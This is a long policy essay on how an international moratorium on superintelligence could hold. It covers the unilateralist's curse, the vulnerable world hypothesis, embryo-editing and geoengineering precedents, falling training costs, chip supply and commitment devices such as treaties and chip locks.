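Bostrom and colleagues suggest several ways to counter the unilateralist's curse. One is for actors to share their evidence and reasoning before anyone decides. But they may still disagree afterwards, and sometimes the evidence itself is dangerous to share.

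Actors who can't communicate can still correct for the curse. A sensible bidder at an auction knows that the winner has often overestimated the prize, so she bids less than her own estimate. Similarly, an actor about to go ahead alone can infer that its own estimate is probably the highest if everyone else has declined. If four actors start out thinking that the project is as likely to be good as bad, the paper calculates that each should go ahead only if its estimate is above 1. For a project with a true value of −1, this reduces the chance that somebody acts from 50% to 9%. If one of the four ignores the rule, the chance is 21%.

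The group could also decide together, by following existing laws or holding a vote. Members can still disagree as long as they comply. If five actors vote and respect the result, a project with a true value of −1 wins a majority only 3% of the time. The paper imagines a fifth country that wants to vote but plans to go ahead whatever the result. With one such actor, the chance that the project goes ahead rises to 17%, slightly more than if that actor had been the only one.

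In mid-1974, a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium held until the Asilomar conference of February 1975, where they agreed on guidelines for resuming the research. This precedent is encouraging, but the moratorium lasted less than a year, and most of the people who had to comply had agreed to it.

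All these remedies need actors who care about the common good and will accept being wrong or outvoted. The forum post *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that the curse does not afflict rational agents. That is fair, but a moratorium also has to survive agents who are less rational, and those who understand the curse but want the prize for themselves.

A vote also raises the question of who gets to vote. If only those able to build superintelligence can vote, the vote excludes everyone who never acquired the means because they thought it too dangerous. A vote among today's leading AI laboratories would have this bias.

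Deferring to the group has costs too. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret record of the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access presumably thought he should not. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* defends unilateral action more generally. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember mavericks' successes better than their failures, and that a wider electorate might have backed Ellsberg. The case for mavericks seems weakest where a mistake would be irreversible, as it could be with superintelligence.

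The curse can also stop a moratorium from starting. If a treaty takes effect only when every capable state has ratified it, the state with the lowest opinion of the treaty can block it. If the treaty takes effect without that state, a capable state is outside it from the first day.

### When actors want different things

Better judgement would not help if the actors had different interests. Weitzman's *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities* (2015) examines this problem using the example of solar geoengineering, which would cool the Earth by putting reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. It cites a rough cost of $8 billion a year, which many countries could afford. If the others can't easily reverse the cooling, the country that wants the most of it sets the temperature for everyone. Weitzman calls that country a "free driver" because it imposes its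 choice on everyone at almost no cost to itself, whereas a free rider leaves others to pay for something they all want.

Suppose five countries with equal populations want 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10 units of particles. Without rules, the world gets 10. Weitzman proposes a world assembly in which raising the level takes three-quarters of the votes and lowering it takes one quarter. Four of the five countries would approve a rise from 0 to 1, but only three would approve a rise from 1 to 2, so the level would stay at 1. He proves that this rule minimises the total loss if every country regards a unit too much as three times as bad as a unit too little.

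He admits that this is a very strong assumption and that the proposal is almost surely naïve, since countries have rarely let an international vote bind them. Still, parties to an AI moratorium could use a similar rule to decide when to raise the capability limit. That would also settle who decides when the conditions in the Statement on Superintelligence have been met. But the country that wanted 10 would have to accept 1, so it has no reason to join unless the others offer it something or threaten it.

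There may be fewer free drivers than the theory suggests. The Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) reports a researcher's finding that rogue players are unlikely to take control of the Earth's temperature. Building superintelligence also currently takes a lot of money and chips. But a successful developer could gain wealth and power that a country cooling the planet would not.

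### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Nick Bostrom, who co-wrote the paper on the unilateralist's curse, considers in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) what would happen if a single person could cause a catastrophe. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but there might be a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Physicists might have tried to keep the method secret, but others would have rediscovered it.

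His hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals before they act, and no institution can reliably solve global coordination problems. People also have a wide range of motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. He defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. He regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks nobody should be confident that it is false.

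Bostrom concludes that a general defence against a technology that any individual could use this way would require continuous surveillance of everyone. He describes a "freedom tag", worn around the neck, with cameras and microphones that send encrypted recordings to AI systems. If the AI systems detect something suspicious, an officer reviews the recording and can send police or a drone. He estimates that the system would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output.

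He also warns that such a system could protect a despotic government from rebellion and leave people with unpopular beliefs nowhere to hide. A later government could abuse even a system kept on standby. He argues that the hypothesis gives a reason in favour of surveillance, but does not say whether that reason outweighs the others.

Critics doubt that the surveillance would work. Ćirković argues in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that expanding police powers could oppress and radicalise people, creating more of those the surveillance is meant to stop. The effect is named after a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites aliens to invade the Earth after the Cultural Revolution has destroyed her family. Ćirković would rather map possible technologies and find the dangerous ones before anybody builds them. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*,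 is sceptical that technology is making the world more vulnerable and warns against relying too much on governance.

The forum post *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* argues that surveillance is neither necessary nor sufficient to prevent a disaster. Vaccines or protective equipment might defeat an engineered virus, and a government that could see everything might still choose not to act. A commenter replied that, if vaccines were enough, the virus would not be a black ball in Bostrom's sense. The reply seems correct, but it relies on the definition of a black ball, and nobody can tell in advance whether a given technology will have a defence.

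*On the vulnerable world hypothesis* objects that few people want to cause a global catastrophe. This is much less reassuring about superintelligence than about weapons, because a person who builds superintelligence may sincerely expect it to cure diseases and end poverty. According to the unilateralist's curse, such a person will turn up if enough people have the means.

### Two people who ignored an informal norm

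In November 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos, in an attempt to make them resistant to HIV. Most scientists in the field thought it far too early to try this, but the norm against it was largely informal, and Chinese criminal law had no specific offence for it. In December 2019, a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. China then changed its criminal code, with effect from March 2021, to punish anyone who implants a gene-edited human embryo.

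Interest in the idea continued after his punishment. 凤凰网's *OpenAI奥尔特曼参投，“设计婴儿”是一门怎样的生意？* (2026), a Chinese article based on reporting by the Financial Times, describes a small industry in the United States. Two embryo-editing companies closed within the past year, Bootstrap Bio because it ran out of money and Manhattan Genomics because its founders quarrelled. A third, Preventive, raised nearly $30 million in 2025 from investors including Sam Altman. In March 2026, Cathy Tie, one of Manhattan's founders, started a new company, Origin Genomics.

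The startup Origin works openly and, according to Stein (2026) in *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*, hopes to prove that the benefits of editing disease-causing genes in embryos outweigh the risks. Tangermann (2026), in *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"*, reported that researchers were alarmed by new university experiments on single-cell human embryos.

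It is hard to tell what He Jiankui's prison sentence deterred. These companies say they are doing research first, whereas he went straight to a pregnancy in secret, and fear of prison may be part of the reason for the difference. But they also have other reasons to be cautious, since editing embryos safely is difficult and a company that wants paying customers has to convince them that it works. A Chinese sentence also has no direct force in New York or San Francisco.

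The second case is Make Sunsets, an American start-up that sells "cooling credits" to pay for balloons carrying sulphur dioxide, which forms reflective particles in the upper atmosphere. Scientists had long avoided geoengineering, which the climate scientist Jessica Wan says was "pretty taboo for a long time" (O'Callaghan, 2026, *'It's extremely controversial'*). In 2022, the company's co-founder Luke Iseman launched two balloons in Mexico without seeking official permission. They carried far too little sulphur dioxide to affect the climate.

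Mexico announced in January 2023 that it would prohibit solar geoengineering experiments, and Make Sunsets continued its launches in the United States. In April 2025, the US Environmental Protection Agency demanded information about them. The company may run out of money before any regulator stops it. *What happened to Make Sunsets?* (Kloosterman, 2026) reported on 2 December that it had 13 months of cash left. Stardust, a better-funded company, has a more cautious business plan than launching first. *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles* (Young, 2026) reports that the company wants governments as its customers.

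Both norms survived a breach because it was small. Scientists could condemn He Jiankui's experiment, and governments could pass laws before many others copied it. But punishing someone who has already built superintelligence may be impossible, because the system may make its owner more powerful than the courts or, if it doesn't work as intended, leave no courts in existence.

### Reaching people who cannot sign

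Criminal law has to apply before the forbidden system exists. China's law on embryos does this by punishing implantation, months before birth. For AI, legislators could punish preparation, such as training a model above the compute limit without a licence or concealing a large cluster of chips. Every participating country would need a similar law, because otherwise developers could move to one without it, as Make Sunsets did.

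Laws against preparation punish people who have not yet harmed anyone, so their wording matters. An offence of "working towards superintelligence" could frighten an academic out of publishing a paper on efficient training, and it would give a government an excuse to prosecute researchers it disliked. A numerical compute limit is much clearer, but a developer who built the same system with compute below the limit would be acting legally. Prison also does little to deter people who believe they are about to save the world. Bostrom similarly argues that deterrence would not stop people who want to destroy the world, even if the police caught every one of them.

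Controlling inputs works better against determined people. Ted Taylor, who designed nuclear weapons for the United States, said a crude bomb needed about a dozen kilograms of plutonium oxide, some high explosive and a few things from a hardware store. Nielsen (2023) recounts this in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* and explains that we are safe from such bombs because plutonium oxide is hard to make and governments control its distribution. Controlling the most advanced chips could offer similar protection against forbidden AI systems, as long as those systems need a great many of them.

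Suppose chip controls reduce the number of actors able to defect from 1,000 to 50, and each still has a 0.1% chance of defecting each year. The chance of getting through one year without a defection rises from 37% to 95%, and the chance of getting through ten years becomes 61%. If criminal law also halves each remaining actor's chance of defecting, the ten-year figure rises to 78%.

Companies that rent out computing power would have to enforce the controls by checking who their largest customers were and what they were running, which could expose trade secrets and private data. Universities and small firms might wait months for licences that a large company's lawyers could obtain quickly. Bostrom suggests a similar arrangement for biology, in which a few closely monitored providers would make DNA to order so that nobody else would need to own a synthesis machine. Having fewer providers makes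 inspection easier but gives them more power over everybody else's research.

Governments could also restrict the publication of model weights and of methods for training more capable systems. The unilateralist's curse applies directly to such restrictions, because a single publisher can make the information available to everyone. In the late 1970s, staff at the magazine *The Progressive* worked out how a hydrogen bomb functions and published their findings because they thought nuclear secrecy was doing more harm than good. Only four governments are thought to have known the secret at the time.

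Voluntary restraint has had some success. In the early 2000s, after two studies that some people thought could help makers of biological weapons, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for information that was easy to misuse. Journal editors can refuse a paper, but anyone can upload a model's weights, and nobody can recall the copies. An effective rule would have to stop people before they published, a form of censorship that American courts are especially reluctant to allow. The rule would also hamper safety research, because outside researchers use open weights to look for flaws that a company has missed or would rather not discuss.

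Taxing the harm would be less intrusive. Nielsen, who wants to limit dangerous technology without giving up liberal institutions, suggests making AI companies pay for the damage their models cause, including models they release openly. This might discourage careless releases of ordinary models, but a tax collected after a catastrophe would come too late to prevent it.

Another drawback of secrecy about methods is that a government reveals part of an idea when it explains why the idea is dangerous. Nielsen observes that early warnings about AI seem to have inspired several people to found what are now the leading AI companies. But a government that explains nothing will struggle to persuade researchers to stay silent. Bostrom considers censorship a stopgap at best, since others can make the same discovery independently, and the length of the delay depends on how hard the discovery is to repeat.

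## Estimating what defection costs and how fast the cost falls

The cost of breaking a moratorium depends on what the person wants to do, though many arguments about a moratorium assume that almost anyone will soon be able to afford it. Running a published model at home takes a gaming computer, and modifying one takes some skill and a little more money. Building a model as good as last year's best takes a few hundred million dollars a year. Building one better than any in existence takes billions. A moratorium with its limit just above today's best models would forbid only building a better one, but the other cases show how quickly an expensive capability can become cheap.

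### Running or modifying a published model

Anyone with a good gaming computer can run a model roughly as capable as the world's best models were a year earlier. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the cost and capability of AI, compared scores on benchmarks (standard sets of tasks) in 2025 and found a lag of 6 to 12 months for models that run on a graphics card costing less than $2,500, according to the text preserved by Longterm Wiki. Epoch AI warned that developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real work may be somewhat longer.

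Such a card can hold a model of about 40 billion parameters. The leading open-weight models are far larger and come closer to the frontier (the best models of the day). In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured each open model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first matched its score on the same index. On 3 December, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag was 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November, and it will grow by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model.

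Other measurements mostly give a slightly longer lag. Epoch AI puts the average since January 2026 at four months on its own index, which combines many benchmarks. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates about 4.4 months by comparing the length of the tasks each kind of model can finish. The forum post *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months on private ones. The private benchmarks are probably the better guide because developers cannot see their questions in advance. Raschka also notes that the laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models.

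The largest open models need more than a gaming card, but not an enormous budget. Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters and would fit on two servers with eight data-centre chips each. Renting them would cost $24 to $48 an hour at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour, the range that Denain and Wu (2026) assume in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 report in which an open model did expert security work for roughly $1,000.

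Modifying a small model can cost even less. PostTrainBench, a test of whether AI can improve other AI, gives an agent ten hours on a single data-centre chip to improve a small open-weight model. Renting the chip for that long would cost $15 to $30 at the same prices. According to the newsletter ImportAI (2026), scores rose from 9.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 23.2% with Claude Opus 4.6, released a little over four months later. Versions of the small models tuned by their own developers scored 51%, so skilled people were still well ahead in March.

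Modifying a trained model may be dangerous even though it only adjusts what the model has already learned. Developers first pretrain a model to predict text and then train it further to reason, write code and follow instructions. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Nearly all the progress came from the later stages of training and the shift to reasoning models. OpenAI spent vastly more than $30 on those stages, but its experience shows how much capability developers can still draw out of a model after pretraining.

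### Matching the frontier

Developers measure a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Denain and Wu convert these into dollars with the formula

cost = FLOP / (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

where peak speed is the number of operations a chip can do per second, about 9.9 × 10^14 for the chip they use, and utilisation is the share of that speed it achieves in practice. For pretraining, they assume 15% to 35%.

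Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, took about 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train. At 25% utilisation and $2 an hour, the formula gives a cost of $13 million, with a range of $7 million to $33 million across Denain and Wu's assumptions. Epoch AI's index rates the model about level with Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025 and which took an estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 86 times as much. Epoch AI labels the Grok figure speculative, but even if it were five times too high, Moonshot would have matched Grok 4 within seven months using about a seventeenth of the compute.

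Nobody could start a company and match the frontier for $13 million, though, because the final training run is only the last step. Denain and Wu examined documents that two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, published when they listed in Hong Kong. Over about a year, MiniMax spent $141 million on computing for research and development, 23% of it on final training runs. Z.ai spent $216 million, 12% of it on final runs. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models.

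Salaries are an additional cost. An older Epoch AI study of models such as GPT-4 found that research staff accounted for 29% to 49% of development costs. A few hundred million dollars a year therefore seems a reasonable estimate of the cost of following some way behind the leading developers. In April 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.1 matched GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index, eight months after OpenAI released GPT-5. Z.ai has published its spending only up to mid-2025, so the actual cost may have been higher.

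### Passing the frontier

Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which charts Epoch AI's estimates, puts the cost of the most expensive training run up to July 2026 at hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times that of GPT-4. An older Epoch AI study found that the cost of such runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016 and projected a run costing more than $1 billion by 2027.

These figures also leave out the cost of exploratory research. OpenAI spent around $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and only about 10% of that went on final runs. If the same ratio holds for the next step, a $1 billion run implies $10 billion of research computing. The leading companies' total budgets are larger. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and Epoch AI puts OpenAI's commitment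 for the year at about $50 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes planned build-outs costing tens to hundreds of billions. Much of this money pays for serving customers, an expense that a government building a secret system could avoid.

Followers spend less because others have already done the exploring. They read published papers, hear rumours, study how a leading model behaves and train their own models on its answers (distillation). Sometimes knowing that something can be done is enough. The newsletter Interconnects describes open models as in "a state of perpetual catch-up", because the best closed models keep moving on to more valuable tasks.

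A lag of three or four months therefore measures how quickly a follower can match what a leader has already done, not how quickly it could take the lead. Mozilla's figures suggest that open models are gaining, since the length of task they can finish doubles every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates held, open models would catch up in about eleven months. Their developers would then have no leader to copy and would have to pay for their own exploration.

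If a moratorium stopped the leaders today, the followers would probably catch up within a year, and dozens of organisations might then have models just below the limit. Going above it would still mean doing something nobody had done before.

### Why the cost falls

Cheaper chips contribute the least to the fall in the cost of defection. The computing power a dollar buys has historically grown by roughly a third a year. At that rate, a training run that costs $1 billion today would still cost $56 million in ten years.

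Better algorithms contribute more, though researchers disagree about how much. Epoch AI compares models' scores on its index with their training compute, and uses statistics to separate the effect of better software from that of extra compute. It concludes that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold each year.

The forum post *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three lower estimates. In an earlier estimate by Epoch AI, the compute requirement halves about every eight months, a 2.8-fold fall each year. In 2025, Amodei guessed that the fall was fourfold a year. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025) collected past and present prices for running benchmarks and found that the price of a given score falls five- to tenfold a year. To isolate the effect of algorithms, the paper looked only at open models, where competition distorts prices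 less, and divided out the falling price of hardware, which left about threefold a year. The three estimates are close, but Epoch AI's concerns training, the one from *The Price of Progress* concerns running a finished model, and Amodei's is a guess.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a published training recipe and a published collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on different combinations, and compared the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data made training 12 times more efficient over the period, and better models made it 3.7 times more efficient. The two effects were mostly independent, so multiplying them gives a combined gain of about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year.

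That is the lowest of the estimates, probably because the experiment was small, covered only pretraining and used only public methods. Patel and Han suspect that selecting data carefully matters less for large models, which can tolerate more poor text. They also think that research on models mainly made very large training runs possible, by stopping them from breaking down. A defector trying to pass the frontier would need that knowledge more than any saving on a small run.

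Copying from stronger models is the hardest cause to measure. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude. A company that copies needs fewer experiments, so one would expect it to spend a larger share of its research computing on final runs. MiniMax does spend a larger share than OpenAI, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to draw a conclusion. A company that spent a tenth of its computing on final runs could cut its bill at most tenfold by skipping everything else, and it could do so only once.

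### Whether the fall is speeding up

Most of these rates describe the years before 2026, and there are signs that progress has since become faster. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. The record covers 13 models, which OpenAI tested on its own code. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to the data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). According to this fit, loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since, about seven times as fast.

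The finding is weak evidence about cost, because a company can also lower its loss by spending more. A forum user, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks higher spending explains part of the result. gw argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then succeeded just as two years of ordinary research produced results. The philosopher Toby Ord also worries that the curve's shape is an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI admits that it had little unseen text to test on. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve on 4 December and noted that loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code.

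More direct evidence comes from inside Anthropic. The company defines "dramatically accelerated progress" as capabilities advancing at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research, with AI plausibly the cause. In an early November filing, it said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concludes from METR's investigation of the company that it had already met the threshold. If the cost of a given capability also fell at double speed, a threefold annual fall would become ninefold, since each year would bring two years' worth of progress.

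### How long a high price would last

If a training run costs C today and the cost falls by a factor of r each year, it will cost C/r^t after t years. The time it takes to reach a lower cost D is log(C/D) / log(r). For a run that costs $1 billion now, this gives the following waiting times in years:

| Annual fall in cost | To $100 million | To $10 million | To $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9-fold (Patel and Han) | 3.6 | 7.2 | 10.8 |
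| Threefold | 2.1 | 4.2 | 6.3 |
| Fourfold (threefold from algorithms, plus cheaper chips) | 1.7 | 3.3 | 5.0 |
| Sixfold (Epoch AI) | 1.3 | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| Tenfold | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |

Many thousands of companies, universities and wealthy people can raise $1 million. On these figures, the price alone would keep them out for between three and eleven years.

The starting price is a guess because nobody has built a superintelligence. If the first one needed a $100 billion training run and the cost fell threefold a year, the wait would be 4.2 years longer. The table also assumes that the trend can continue until the cost has fallen a thousandfold. Researchers may run out of ways to cut the cost well before then, particularly if some abilities appear only in very large models. The cost of copying a superintelligence would also start to fall only after someone had built one, and a defector under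 a moratorium would have to pay for the exploratory research as well.

Falling costs also weaken any compute limit that negotiators set. Suppose they forbid training runs above 10^26 FLOP. A run of that size would cost about $225 million at the prices and utilisation in the Kimi example. If a given capability takes three times less compute each year, then after three years a developer could reach it with 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, less than the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3.2 model in 2025. The parties would have to either keep lowering the limit until it covered ordinary commercial models or accept increasingly capable systems below it. Epoch AI projects that tens to hundreds of models would exceed 10^26 FLOP by 2030 if the parties did nothing and the industry kept growing.

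### Whether a moratorium would slow the fall

A moratorium would remove some of the causes of the falling cost. The leaders pay for most of the exploration that followers learn from, and OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion on it in 2024. If no one trained stronger models, the followers would have no better answers to train on and no new hints about what works. A halt could also prevent AI systems from speeding up AI research further. If a moratorium halved the speed of the decline, the cost would fall 1.7-fold a year instead of threefold, and the $1 billion run would take 12.6 years to reach $1 million.

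But much of the decline would continue. Companies could still sell models below the limit, and they would earn more by making those models cheaper to train and run. More efficient ways of training permitted models will often work for forbidden ones. The recipes and text datasets that Patel and Han used are already public, so nobody can withdraw them. Today's AI systems could also continue doing research, and there are enough chips to run a great many of them. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* includes an estimate that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million frontier agents at once, or billions of agents using efficient open models.

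Progress could also accumulate unused during a moratorium. If gw is right about OpenAI, two years of research produced gains within months once the company scaled up again. A state that broke a moratorium after five years might get a similar jump from five years of published work, and the other parties would have less time to react than they expected from past trends.

A moratorium would probably slow the fall in the cost of defection without stopping it, and it would do more to keep people from passing the frontier than from matching it. The parties could slow the fall further by restricting research on efficiency, but this would have a major drawback, because the same research makes ordinary AI affordable for hospitals and schools.

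### Who has the chips

A defector needs chips as well as money. At 25% utilisation, a 100-day training run would need about 2,700 data-centre chips to match the size of Kimi K2.5's and about 234,000 to match Grok 4's.

Very few companies can make advanced AI chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes most of them, including Nvidia's. It depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells, and three companies make nearly all the fast memory the chips need. A moratorium could therefore control new supply through a handful of firms, as long as their governments took part.

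China is trying to build a separate supply of AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which uses the company's own Ascend chips, has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. One site is limited evidence of a country's capacity, but the gap suggests that China would currently struggle to train the largest models on its own chips.

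Control over new chips doesn't affect those that customers already have. Researchers count AI chips in H100-equivalents, after a widely used Nvidia model. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI has about 1.7 million, and thinks that most of the world's AI computing is probably used for something other than frontier work. Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of them in the third quarter of 2026 alone. A run like Kimi's would need 2,700 chips, less than 0.2% of that quarter's shipments. An inspector might well miss a run that small, though one using 234,000 chips would be hard to overlook.

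The chips do not all have to be in one place, either. ImportAI's March issue covered Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters that participants trained together over the internet on about 1.1 trillion tokens, or pieces of words. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, that took about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, a twelfth of the figure for Kimi K2.5 and a thousandth of the estimate for Grok 4. Large runs are difficult to do this way because the sites have to exchange results over connections far slower than the cables inside a data centre. Spreading the work out does not reduce the number of chips needed, so it affects a defector's choice of location more than the cost of training.

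### Which actors can do what

An individual can run a published model today, and a university group or a small company can modify one. Any government that can find a few hundred million dollars, several thousand chips and a skilled team could match last year's frontier, and so could many large companies with the same resources. Fewer organizations could pass it. Epoch AI identifies five laboratories with frontier-scale computing in late 2025: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Anthropic and SpaceX's AI division. The US and Chinese governments could presumably assemble as much if they made it a priority.

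Theft would lower the cost of defection faster than any trend in prices. Someone who stole the weights of a forbidden model would need only enough chips to run it, which might cost thousands of dollars rather than billions. A discovery that made training much cheaper would have a similar effect if it leaked or others made it independently. AI systems that could do the exploration themselves would also remove much of the advantage that the leading laboratories get from their staff, although the experiments would still need chips. But if superintelligence needs far more compute than today's largest training runs, the number of capable actors could stay small for many years.

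A halt agreed now would have to bind perhaps ten companies and governments. If a forbidden system cost $1 billion at the start and that cost fell by two-thirds each year, then after a little over four years the halt would have to bind everyone who could raise $10 million.

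## Choosing a commitment device that binds

Only about ten companies and governments matter today, so each can ask the others for something firmer than a promise, such as a treaty, a domestic law, a deposit, an outside enforcer or locks built into chips. Some of these would bind a determined government for years, while others would barely delay it.

### Gaining by giving up options

Having more options can weaken a bargainer's position. Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), later the second chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), illustrates this with the sale of a house. The buyer would pay up to $20,000, and the seller knows it. The buyer therefore makes an enforceable $5,000 bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would now cost him $22,000 in total, more than the house is worth to him, so the seller can either accept $16,000 or keep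 the house.

Schelling recalls in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that he had the idea in graduate school and then saw it in practice throughout five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations.

The parties to a moratorium would bind themselves so that others believe their promises. Schelling compares this to a company's "right" to be sued, which helps the company borrow because few people would lend to a company they could not take to court. No court could make a great power stop training a model, so it has to find some other way to put itself at risk if it breaks its promise.

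Some of the alternatives are drastic. Two countries that agree not to use an island for military purposes may have to make it useless to both, and the equivalent here would be dismantling the largest data centres. A gentler method is to divide the promise into small parts. If two people each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross, whoever pays second is tempted to keep the money, but if they pay in instalments, neither risks more than one instalment at a time. Similarly, two states that each have 200,000 chips to retire could switch them off 10,000 at a time. This works better for starting a halt than for maintaining one, because once the last chips are off, neither side has an instalment left to withhold.

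### Why good plans come undone

A government can sincerely announce a sensible policy and still have good reason to abandon it later. Economists call this time inconsistency. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) illustrates it with houses on a flood plain.

Suppose houses on a floodplain are worth 10 to their owners, a flood would do 20 of damage, and dams would cost 15. It is best if nobody builds there. The government announces that it will never pay for dams, but once the houses exist, dams cost less than a flood. People foresee that the government will pay, so they build, and society ends up 5 worse off than if the plain had stayed empty. If the government could not pay for dams, nobody would build.

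In this example, the best plan would have taken into account how the government's decision affects whether people build. By the time the government decides, people have already built, so it correctly ignores that effect. It therefore departs from the best plan without being foolish or short-sighted.

A company could do the same thing under a moratorium by building a data centre far larger than any permitted model needs. The government has said it will never license a forbidden training run, but it would then face an idle building, angry investors and thousands of jobs at risk. If the company expects to get a licence in the end, the government's announcement will not stop it from building.

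Between states, the temptation to defect grows with time. A government might sincerely plan a ten-year halt, then find in the sixth year that training has become much cheaper or that its scientists have made a discovery its rivals lack. Its rivals can foresee this when they sign. Kydland and Prescott point out that a new administration changes people's expectations at once, so rivals would also react to a change of leader before any law changed.

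"Rules Rather than Discretion" (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) recommends simple rules, so that everyone can see when a government departs from them, and recommends making them slow to change except in an emergency. For example, Congress could legislate economic rules that take effect only after two years. The emergency exception would be awkward in a moratorium, because a government that wanted to resume AI development would probably call its rival's progress an emergency.

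### Four tests

These two theories suggest four questions to ask of any device.

The other parties need to be able to see a commitment and tell whether it has been kept. One that nobody knows about gives up flexibility for nothing. In 1950, the agency running the Marshall Plan said it would give more aid to countries with sound policies and less to the rest. But as Schelling notes, it had not set baseline amounts, so nobody could have checked whether it had raised or cut any country's aid.

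A commitment device should be hard to undo. The buyer's bet is weak because the seller could pay the third person a modest sum to cancel it. Schelling suggests betting with many people at once, because it is hard to bring them all into the negotiation. Parties to a moratorium should likewise avoid giving one friendly government the power to release them from their commitments.

Penalties work best when they are triggered by acts that others can observe, even if those acts do no harm. For example, it may be easier to punish people for carrying weapons than for using them. If the limit is vague, both sides will have reasons to overlook a breach, since enforcing the penalty hurts them both.

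One test of a commitment device is whether it survives a change of government or owner. Kydland and Prescott's time-inconsistency problem is hardest when the person who must keep the promise is not the one who made it. A company's own safety policy, for instance, lasts only as long as its board wants it to.

| Device | What others can see | Cost of undoing it | What sets it off | After a change of government |
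|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | The text, plus whatever inspectors find | A few months' notice and some loss of reputation | A breach that the parties agree has happened | Lasts until the new government withdraws |
| Domestic statute | The text, but not always its enforcement | A vote of the legislature | A prosecutor's decision | Lasts until repeal |
| Deposit | The balance and who holds it | The sum at stake | A ruling by the holder | The new government inherits the loss |
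| Outside body | Its rules and findings | A dispute over funding or membership | The body's own finding | Lasts while members support it |
| Chip lock | The design and what the chips report | Breaking or replacing the chips | The computation itself | The new government cannot rewrite the rules alone |

### Treaties, statutes and outside bodies

A treaty is a visible commitment, but states can usually leave it easily. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a state withdraw with three months' notice. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in June 2002, six months after giving notice, as the text allowed. Under a three-month clause, a state that waited out the notice period and then began a 100-day training run would have its system a little over six months after giving notice. Negotiators could ask for a two-year notice period, but a government that has decided to leave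 may not wait that long.

To bind companies, a government also needs a domestic statute, which is harder to revoke than an executive order. But one US Congress cannot bind the next, which could repeal even a clause that delayed any repeal for two years.

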